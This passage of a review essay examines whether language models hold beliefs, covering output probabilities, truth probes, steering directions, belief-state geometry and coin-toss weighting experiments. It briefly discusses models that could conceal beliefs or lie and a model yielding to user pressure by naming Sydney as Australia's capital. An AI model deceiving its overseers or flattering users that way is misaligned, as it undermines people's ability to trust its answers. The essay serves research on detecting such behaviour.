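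Keeling and Street reject a principle of the same form, which they call the Normalised Bridge Principle. They argue that "Yes" counts because of what it means, so "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" should count too, since they also express an attitude to the proposition. But if a model gives a probability of 0.70 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "probably", there are two scales of confidence, one in the probabilities and one in the words, and no obvious way to merge them.

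Hofweber and colleagues left such replies out because they read "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's own state. If the comment helped to determine the degree of belief, it would be hard to ask whether the model's expressions of confidence match its beliefs. This reasoning works well enough for "I am quite sure" but badly for hedged replies. Suppose a model, asked whether p, gives a probability of 0.95 to "Probably not", 0.04 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No". If hedged replies don't count, its degree of belief in p is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.80, even though it would nearly always call p improbable.

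Two further difficulties remain whichever words count. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street see no principled reason to prefer one wording. The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The model first gives each token k a raw score xₖ, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

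pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates and "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of T = 1, it has a probability of 0.90 at T = 0.5 and 0.63 at T = 2, though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Keeling and Street accept that T = 1 is a reasonable standard, because it is typically the value used in training. Asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers has the same problem, since the frequencies of one-token answers approach the same probabilities and so also depend on the temperature.

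Hofweber and colleagues say that their definition covers only "revealed belief", the belief a model shows in its answers, and does not work for a model that has learned to lie. This limit matters because finding concealed beliefs is one of the main reasons for wanting a belief direction.

### Where likely text and true text part

Common misconceptions are the best-known case in which likely text is false. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong, so a model that imitates human writing tends to get them wrong too. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, counting the candidate answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. The models were right on only 28.7% to 39.5% of the questions. This shows that the likeliest answer is often false, but it doesn't show that the model believes something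 else, because a model trained on the writing of people who believe a myth may believe it too.

Fiction shows the difference between likelihood and belief more clearly. After "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker", the token "Street" is nearly certain, but we wouldn't infer that the model believes Holmes was a real person. A model can also give a sentence a low probability because its phrasing is unusual. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level" is far more likely than "One hundred, on the Celsius scale, is where water at the sea's own level takes to boiling", even though someone who believes one should believe the other.

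A persuasive user can shift the probabilities without supplying any evidence. If a user insists several times that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an apology followed by "Sydney" becomes a more likely continuation. The evidence suggests that an internal reading can shift along with the output. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the first turn of a conversation, then applied it unchanged to the same questions after the user had spoken again. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, the probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept.

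*Not One Belief* also describes an earlier experiment by Kumaran, in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, whereas calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. Researchers call both measures "confidence", but if belief is what guides a decision, reported confidence was closer to belief in that experiment.

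### The objection that a model only predicts tokens

Some critics conclude from the gap between likelihood and belief that a model has no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) discuss two versions of this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings together linguistic forms according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow other words, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. On his view, some of its outputs look like statements of fact only to human readers.

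Levinstein and Herrmann answer with the example of an investor who cares only about returns. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make money. In decision theory, a rational agent likewise pursues only utility but needs probabilities to choose well. Similarly, being able to do arithmetic helps a model predict the last line of a worked calculation.

This reply shows that the objection's conclusion doesn't follow, and Levinstein and Herrmann claim little more for it. They cite evolutionary models in which false beliefs are advantageous, and others in which a creature gains nothing by forming beliefs. They consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs. They also leave open whether the internal quantities that a model uses for prediction can be true or false.

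Hofweber and colleagues raise a subtler version of the objection, which grants that a model represents the world. They argue that a belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it is false. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. When a model has been trained only to predict text, its internal states serve their purpose if they help predict it. If a simplified, false picture of the world predicted the text best, that picture would not be defective by the standard of the training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs. Models later trained to be truthful may have them, because truth has then become part of what their internal states are for. They acknowledge a weakness in this last step, since human raters reward answers they think are true.

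The investor example only partly answers this argument. Her beliefs serve her profits, but a false one is still a mistake, so a state can be a belief even if it is a means to something else. The example leaves open what makes truth the standard for a state, a philosophical question that no probe can settle. The answer affects how to interpret the experiments. A researcher might find the same truth direction in a model before and after training it for truthfulness, and on Hofweber and colleagues' view, it could be a belief direction only after the training.

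### Do activations reveal more than outputs?

Early studies found that probes were often slightly more accurate than the model's own answers, which could not happen if output likelihood were all a probe could find. Some researchers took this as a sign that models "know" one thing and say another. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements between probes and outputs in two models trained only to predict text, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a correct and an incorrect answer. They then trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to classify question-and-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage each method got right on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual assertions (CREAK).

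| Questions | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe was more accurate than the output in every comparison, but the output's errors seldom fit the idea of a hidden correct belief. If the model had such a belief, the output should often be confidently wrong where the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues called this pattern "deception", without implying any intent, and found a significant number of cases only in CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was merely unsure, or the two did well on different questions. A weighted average of the two, with weights chosen on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons.

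The comparison also favoured the probe because the probe had been trained on labelled answers and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs became 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, while the probe remained 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ. They used a single prompt format and thought that better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK, where the original outputs were barely more accurate than chance.

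Marks and Tegmark tested another possibility, that a truth direction is just a direction for likely text. They collected 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token, according to LLaMA-13B, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. These probes could also separate true from false statements about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood are closely correlated. The probes did worse than chance on other datasets, particularly those where true statements were less likely than false ones. The truth directions in these models therefore can't just be directions for likely text.

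A second experiment gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far this moved the model toward treating them as true, on a scale where 1 is complete success. In LLaMA-2-13B, a truth direction built from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and the likelihood direction, which was the control, scored 0.70. That difference is small, though they chose a test in which the likely statements are mostly the true ones.

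Their control rules out the likelihood of the sentence as an explanation, but not the likelihood that the model answers "true" when asked about it, which is much closer to Hofweber and colleagues' definition. Studies in 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined whether activations improve on the model's answers or its confidence in them.

Armstrong and colleagues report some of the largest gains. They built a difference-of-means direction from fifty questions with right and wrong answers, then picked the answer furthest along it for each new question. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA to between 72.1% and 81.2%, which is 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points higher than picking the most probable answer. On two sets of factual and exam questions, the gain was up to 32 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

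The gains are real, but the comparison has the same flaw as the one in 2023, because the direction came from fifty labelled examples and the output probabilities used none. The direction also depended on the type of question. One built from factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, so the high scores there required examples from TruthfulQA itself. A probe trained on those examples might detect how correct answers in that test tend to be worded, which has little to do with what the model believes.

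In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found a similar gap for numbers. A linear regression on a model's activations estimated statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets more accurately than the model's written answers did. They often needed only a few dozen labelled examples, and the result held for models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before it answers. A variant that used no labelled examples of the statistic in question was also more accurate than the written answers, which resolves part of the objection about labels.

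Even so, a more accurate estimate need not be the model's own estimate. Levinstein and Herrmann describe someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions, and the uncle buys shares according to what he believes. A probe is trained to be accurate itself, so it can likewise turn a model's mistakes into correct answers.

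When researchers make better use of the outputs, most of the probes' advantage disappears. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's output confidence beat a probe in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two methods on computer code. The probe scored 0.842 against 0.838 for output confidence in one model, and 0.677 against 0.703 in another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which method did better depended on the measure of calibration.

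These comparisons test the probe against the output. A more informative test is to give a predictor everything available from the outputs, then add the activations and see whether it improves. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, adding the activations raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama, but the outputs had left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the largest passed the study's stricter check.

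*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used the same approach to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. Adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from just below zero to 0.137. With only 135 groups of problems, the study could have missed or overstated a modest effect.

A probe may partly be detecting how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations early in a model's reasoning, before it had committed to an answer. When the study compared answers to different questions, activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty. But they could still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question. Difficulty can't explain this second result, so it is more interesting as evidence of belief than a higher overall score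 would be.

Activations usually carry a little information about correctness that the outputs lack. Most of the models in these comparisons are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones could differ.

### What a belief measure has to predict

Correctness may also be the wrong thing to predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over predictions using the prompt alone. It points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. But the model's own computation determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its activations must carry some trace of which it will do.

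Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that one kind of false answer produces activations much like those of a true answer, and concluded that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truth. That similarity is a problem for an error detector but not for a belief direction, which should put a model's sincere mistakes on the true side.

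A belief measure must instead predict something about the model that its output likelihood does not. The requirement is needed because a model computes its output probabilities from its activations, so a probe with a good score may only be recovering those probabilities. Let s be a statement's position along the direction, ℓ the output likelihood, and Y something that the model does later. The direction adds nothing if

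Y ⊥ s | ℓ

a condition of the same form as the one that Yamin and colleagues set for stated probabilities. To make the comparison fair, ℓ should include the probabilities of assent and dissent under several wordings, and a researcher should fit it with the same labelled examples as the probe.

A test of whether a belief direction predicts anything that output likelihood does not must use cases where the model's output and its belief could differ. When an honest model answers a plain question, its output may reflect its belief so well that even a perfect belief direction would add nothing. Suppose a user has pressed a model until "Sydney" is its most probable answer when asked for Australia's capital, and then asks it to book a flight for a visit to the national parliament. If the direction still places "Canberra is the capital of Australia" on the true side, and the model books a flight to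 Canberra, the direction has predicted something that the likelihood did not. If the model books a flight to Sydney, the likelihood was the better predictor.

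## Equal predictions that rest on different beliefs

Even if a model's output probabilities were perfect predictions, they would not be enough to determine what it believes, because two observers can make the same correct prediction from different amounts of evidence and then disagree as soon as both learn something new.

A coin is the simplest example. Ana and Ben don't know its probability of heads, and both start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Someone with this prior who has seen k heads in n tosses should predict heads on the next toss with probability

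p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Ana has seen one head in two tosses, so she predicts heads with probability 2/4, or 0.5. Ben has seen twenty heads in forty, so he predicts it with probability 21/42, which is also 0.5. They both watch the next toss, which lands heads. Ana's prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.6, while Ben's rises to 22/43, or about 0.51. Before that toss, questions about its outcome alone could not have revealed that Ana still thought it quite possible that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, while Ben, after forty tosses, thought this very unlikely.

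### The belief state of a known process

*Computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction, describes exactly what Ana and Ben disagree about. It assumes that the data come from a process whose hidden states determine how likely each observation is. An observer's belief state is the probability distribution over these hidden states, given everything observed so far. For the coin, the hidden state is the probability of heads, so a belief state is a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The prediction is the average of this curve, which is 0.5 for both Ana and Ben, even though Ana's curve is broad and Ben's is narrow.

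Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who knows the rule, but not where in the cycle the text begins, gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Each new token x then changes the belief state η, written as a row of probabilities, to

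η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of printing x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the observer first sees a 1. The process prints the fixed 1 with probability 1/3, and a random bit that comes out as 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. The next symbol is therefore a random bit that comes out as 0 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the fixed 0 also with probability 1/3. So if the observer then sees a 0, the process is equally likely to print the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 next.

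| Tokens seen so far | Belief about what comes next (fixed 0, fixed 1, random bit) | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, with probability 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | certainly 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | certainly 0 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token, but after seeing a single 0, the observers in the last two rows become certain of opposite things.

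Shai and colleagues reasoned that a model trained only to predict the next token should still distinguish such belief states, because a distinction that doesn't help predict the next token may help several tokens later. They trained small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, on processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. For every input, they calculated the ideal observer's belief state, then used linear regression to look for it in the activations.

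In one process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state, and the reachable points form a fractal. A linear map from the model's 64-number activations reproduced this pattern. A map fitted on only 20% of the inputs still reproduced it, while a map fitted to belief states assigned to the wrong inputs sent every point to the centre of the triangle. In this process, though, different belief states also give different next-token predictions, so a model that stored only its next-token prediction could have produced the same pattern.

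Results from another process rule out that explanation. This process generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between belief states in the model's activations closely matched the distances the theory predicts (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that a model can represent more about the future than its next-token prediction shows.

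A probe on a single layer can miss a model's belief states. Shai and colleagues could not find the belief states of this process in any one layer, and recovered them only by joining the activations of all the layers. A single direction also can't represent most belief states, since a distribution over three hidden states already takes two numbers. One direction is enough when there are only two possibilities, such as true and false, and nothing else about the evidence matters.

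Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models use these representations to update. They cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear representation.

### From toy processes to ordinary text

Several follow-up papers are about how a transformer arrives at such a representation. The update rule works one token at a time, but attention uses many earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction to fit the limits of attention. The modified equations predict both where the model attends and the shapes that appear in its intermediate activations.

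A model can also predict well without carrying a belief state from token to token. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process. The transformer attended mainly to a few recent tokens, and its output closely matched a formula that uses only the last eight observations. They also gave data from 75 hidden-state processes to 12 pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal observer's as the text grew longer, but no single algorithm explained them all.

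Ordinary language is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea could therefore calculate the ideal observer's belief about which direction was active at every token. A new model with 110 million parameters, trained only on the text, represented that belief with an R² of 0.49. A probe picked the correct direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

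Most of that success may come from recognising the style of the current passage. A control model, trained on text in which the active direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The 0.08 advantage over this control depends on knowing which states can follow which, and, as expected, it disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at text before the first switch. So the experiment supports belief updating in natural-looking text, but less strongly than the headline figure suggests.

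The evidence is weaker still when no variable has been planted. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might jointly encode a distribution over hidden states. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, position within the group predicted the next token better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups did. Levinson calls this preliminary. The groups seem to track things like grammatical person or sentence complexity, which are quite different from beliefs about geography.

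### Content and weight

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used the coin example to test whether language models distinguish Ana's belief from Ben's. They call the current prediction the *content* of a belief. The belief's *weight* is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. For an ideal observer, the weight is the amount of evidence already seen, so Ana's belief has a weight of 2 and Ben's has a weight of 40.

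To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave a model evidence with a proportion π of heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and asked for a prediction. They repeated this for several values of π and κ and fitted the line

p = c + a·π + S·κ

Here a is the influence that the old evidence still has, and S is the influence of the new. The weight is then

w = m · a / S

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82, or about 0.78, and S is 16/82, or about 0.20. The formula gives 16 × 64/16 = 64, the number of tosses seen first. If a model had a = 0.5 and S = 0.4, its weight would be 16 × 0.5/0.4 = 20, so it would be treating the 64 tosses as if they were only 20. Squeezing all of a model's answers towards 0.5 shrinks a and S by the same factor, so the weight does not change.

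Li and colleagues ran the test on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model the evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary with the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin. They then asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would answer both questions from the same belief. Every weight in the results selected here should be 64.

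| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models weighted 64 observations as if there were 20 to 53 of them when they were given as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were given as a summary. Larger models' weights were no closer to 64, although the three largest models gave the record and the summary similar weights when asked about the next toss.

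Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that needs no fitted line. For the six models they ran themselves, they picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to nearly the same answer about the next toss, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four models, the answer moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far after both.

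Some of these weights are averages over different kinds of answers. When Qwen3-235B was asked about the next 100 tosses after reading a summary, 74% of its answers repeated the old proportion, and most of the others took the new tosses into account in some way. Its weight of 100 therefore may not describe any single answer.

In the smaller models, even the content depended on how Li and colleagues measured it. The probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads as the next token followed a record of 64 tosses fairly well, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 is an exact match. Its stated number of heads in the next 100 tosses barely followed the record (slope 0.02). Smolin and Wilder found that one number could account for many answers from strong models, but for a model like this one, a researcher would need at least one number for each way of asking.

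Most of the problem disappeared when Li and colleagues let three of the models reason in writing before answering. 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. They used the written counts even when they had miscounted. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, the written and true counts implied different predictions, and 179 of those answers matched the written counts.

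Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning off, gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning they could not switch off, gave them the weight of 66. GPT-6 Sol gave a record about the right weight but gave a summary the weight of only 39 to 49 observations. The study therefore shows a clear weakness in open models that answer directly, but this finding should not be extended to every language model. Li and colleagues cannot tell how the proprietary models get better results, because they see only the replies.

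### What a steering direction installs

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Li and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction that points from records with 25% heads to records with 75% heads. They added it once, at the last few tokens of a record of 16 tosses, and measured the probability of heads as the next token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering at first produced 92% to 109% of the difference that real records produce. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steering effect remained, compared with 42% for a real record. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% remained, compared with 43%. An equally long passage about a town library left the effect in place in both models, so the new evidence caused the loss, not the extra text.

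The steering also had little effect on either model's answers about the next 100 tosses, although it changed their next-token predictions. The apparent belief it produced gave way to new evidence much faster than a belief based on real tosses. A researcher who looked only at the next token would have concluded that the model now believed the coin was biased.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running count of their evidence and instead re-estimate the amount from the text each time they answer. The steering adds no tosses to the text, so the text contains no evidence for the new answer. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything after the record in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for the last 16 tosses had already taken the hidden ones into account. If those activations had carried a full belief state forward, hiding the earlier tosses should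 have made little difference. Instead, the weight fell to 29% of its original value and the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34%. The test doesn't rule out a separate store of weight somewhere in the model, but it is evidence against a belief state carried by the last tokens alone.

Attempts to increase the weight directly also failed. Li and colleagues subtracted the average activations for records of 8 tosses from those for records of 64, then added the difference to the activations for a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still carried the weight of only 3 to 5 observations, compared with 17 for the long one.

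Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. When Li and colleagues steered it at 16 tokens, it kept 40% of the effect after 16 new tosses, compared with 29% of the effect of a real record. Its answer about the next 100 tosses also changed. Three quarters of this model's layers carry a summary forward from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens, which might explain why the change lasted. The steering test included only one such model, so they could not separate the effect of this design from that of other differences between the models. The remaining three models gave no usable next-token probabilities for the test.

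Steering that continues throughout the text has the opposite problem. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered models towards personas while giving them examples of the persona's answers. In their account, steering adds a constant to the log odds of the persona, and each example adds evidence. This account's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. With two rival hypotheses, this constant acts just like a prior, so it is reasonable to describe steering as a change of belief in that case.

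Adding a constant of 1 to the log odds raises a prediction of 0.5 to 0.73. It would still do so after a thousand tosses that were half heads, when any initial opinion about the coin should have faded. Li and colleagues found that steering they kept in place acted as an offset that new tosses failed to remove. The same kind of intervention can therefore make an answer too easy or too hard to change, depending on how long the intervention lasts.

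The same gap could affect truth directions. Marks and Tegmark measured only the immediate effect of pushing false statements along such a direction, which tests content. To find out whether the model has acquired anything like a belief, a researcher would also have to give the model evidence afterwards and compare its response with that of a model that had learned the claim from text.

### No ideal observer for "Paris is in France"

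All of these experiments depend on knowing what an ideal observer would believe. A short formula gives the answer for the coin, but for "Paris is in France" nobody can list the hidden states of the process that produced the training text or say what prior a model should start from. The evidence is also hard to count, because most people who write web pages placing Paris in France learned it from the same kinds of sources, so a million such pages are not a million independent observations. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that exact belief states become impossible to calculate as processes grow, and that belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a model's activations have.

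The difficulty appears even in the coin task when the evidence includes testimony. In some of Li and colleagues' prompts, a source with a stated record of accuracy reported the probability of heads. How far an observer should trust the report after seeing new tosses depends on what the source does when it is wrong, which the prompts did not specify. The models that reasoned in writing handled this differently. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right, and Qwen3.5-122B often combined the report and the tosses according to the source's accuracy. All of these are recognisable ways to treat testimony, which is also where nearly all of a language model's information about Paris comes from.

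Part of the method still applies to language models, because comparing a record with its summary requires only that the two contain the same evidence. A researcher could give a model either ten witness reports about an unfamiliar town or a faithful summary of them, then check whether later evidence changes its predictions equally in both cases. Li and colleagues propose a similar comparison for beliefs that come from training, in which two models are fine-tuned to make the same prediction, one on examples and the other directly on the target probability. If contrary evidence changed one model's prediction much more than the other's, their beliefs would differ in weight, even though nobody would know the correct weight.

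## Accuracy, coherence and uniformity as tests of a direction

Nobody can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about Paris, so researchers need other ways to check whether a direction records belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
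- Coherence: the readings obey logic or the probability rules, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the representation works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way that belief guides action, when it produces its output.

A researcher can check accuracy, coherence and uniformity by reading activations alone, but checking use requires experiments on what the model does with them. Herrmann and Levinstein expect no single standard to be enough.

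### Accuracy and the word "not"

Beliefs can be false, but Herrmann and Levinstein still require accuracy because beliefs should help to explain why language models perform so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Davidson made a similar point about people. An interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language has to start by assuming that they are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require accuracy only on suitable questions. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be fairer to a model whose training text was misleading, but it is much harder to say what a model could reasonably believe after being trained on most of the internet.

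For yes-or-no readings, accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. Readings between 0 and 1 need a scoring rule that rewards reporting one's actual confidence. The Brier score, for example, gives a reading p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure that a statement is true has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for answering 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for answering 0.9.

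In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, so it could not succeed by learning the details of that topic, and the probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA-30B and got similar results. They then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly, as a range over three layers.

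| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated, after training on all the plain statements and on negated ones from the other column's topic | 53–60 | 57–63 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that classified 82% of plain statements correctly but ignored the word "not" would classify only 18% of the negated ones correctly. The probes scored about 40% on negated statements of scientific facts, which suggests that they often treated a negated statement much like the plain one. Even when trained on the plain version of every test statement, along with several hundred negated statements about another topic, they did little better than chance.

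Many researchers now add negated statements to the training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a harder problem remains, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable test set. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is both true and widely accepted, and "Penguins can fly" is neither. To tell these properties apart, a researcher needs true statements that few people accept or false ones that most people do. Popular myths are false statements of this kind, but researchers rely on experts to identify them, so "accepted by the scientific community" would still fit every label. Any labels have to come from some source, and "agrees with that source" will fit them perfectly. Where sources disagree, as they do on whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, the researcher has no label to use.

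Labels can also be wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann do not consider clearly true. A probe that followed textbooks could score better on such an item than one that followed the truth.

Accuracy on settled facts is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers first find a reliable way to identify true beliefs and then extend it to false ones. Suppose a direction built from settled facts classifies 95% of new settled facts correctly. A researcher could then keep the direction fixed and collect 100 false statements that the model accepts, judging by its answers and decisions. If the direction classifies 90 of them as true, its accuracy on these statements is only 10%, which is the kind of result a belief direction should give. The false statements should be unusual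 ones, such as implanted facts, because with popular myths the direction could again be tracking what is widely accepted instead of what the model believes.

### Coherence without labels

We can test coherence on questions that nobody can answer. We don't know whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model that gives this a probability of 0.5 should also give 0.5 to an odd number. Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, theories of rational belief assign a degree of belief to every logical combination of the claims they cover, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the sentence that joins them with "and". Second, a sound measurement should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because they describe the same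 scene. Third, if two wordings of one claim produced very different readings, it would be unclear what the model believed.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned part of this standard into a way of finding a direction without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". After recording the activations for both texts, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe, which gives the "Yes" text a score p⁺ and the "No" text a score p⁻, to make this loss small:

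L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The method needs both parts of its loss. The first, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of the scores is zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
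| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

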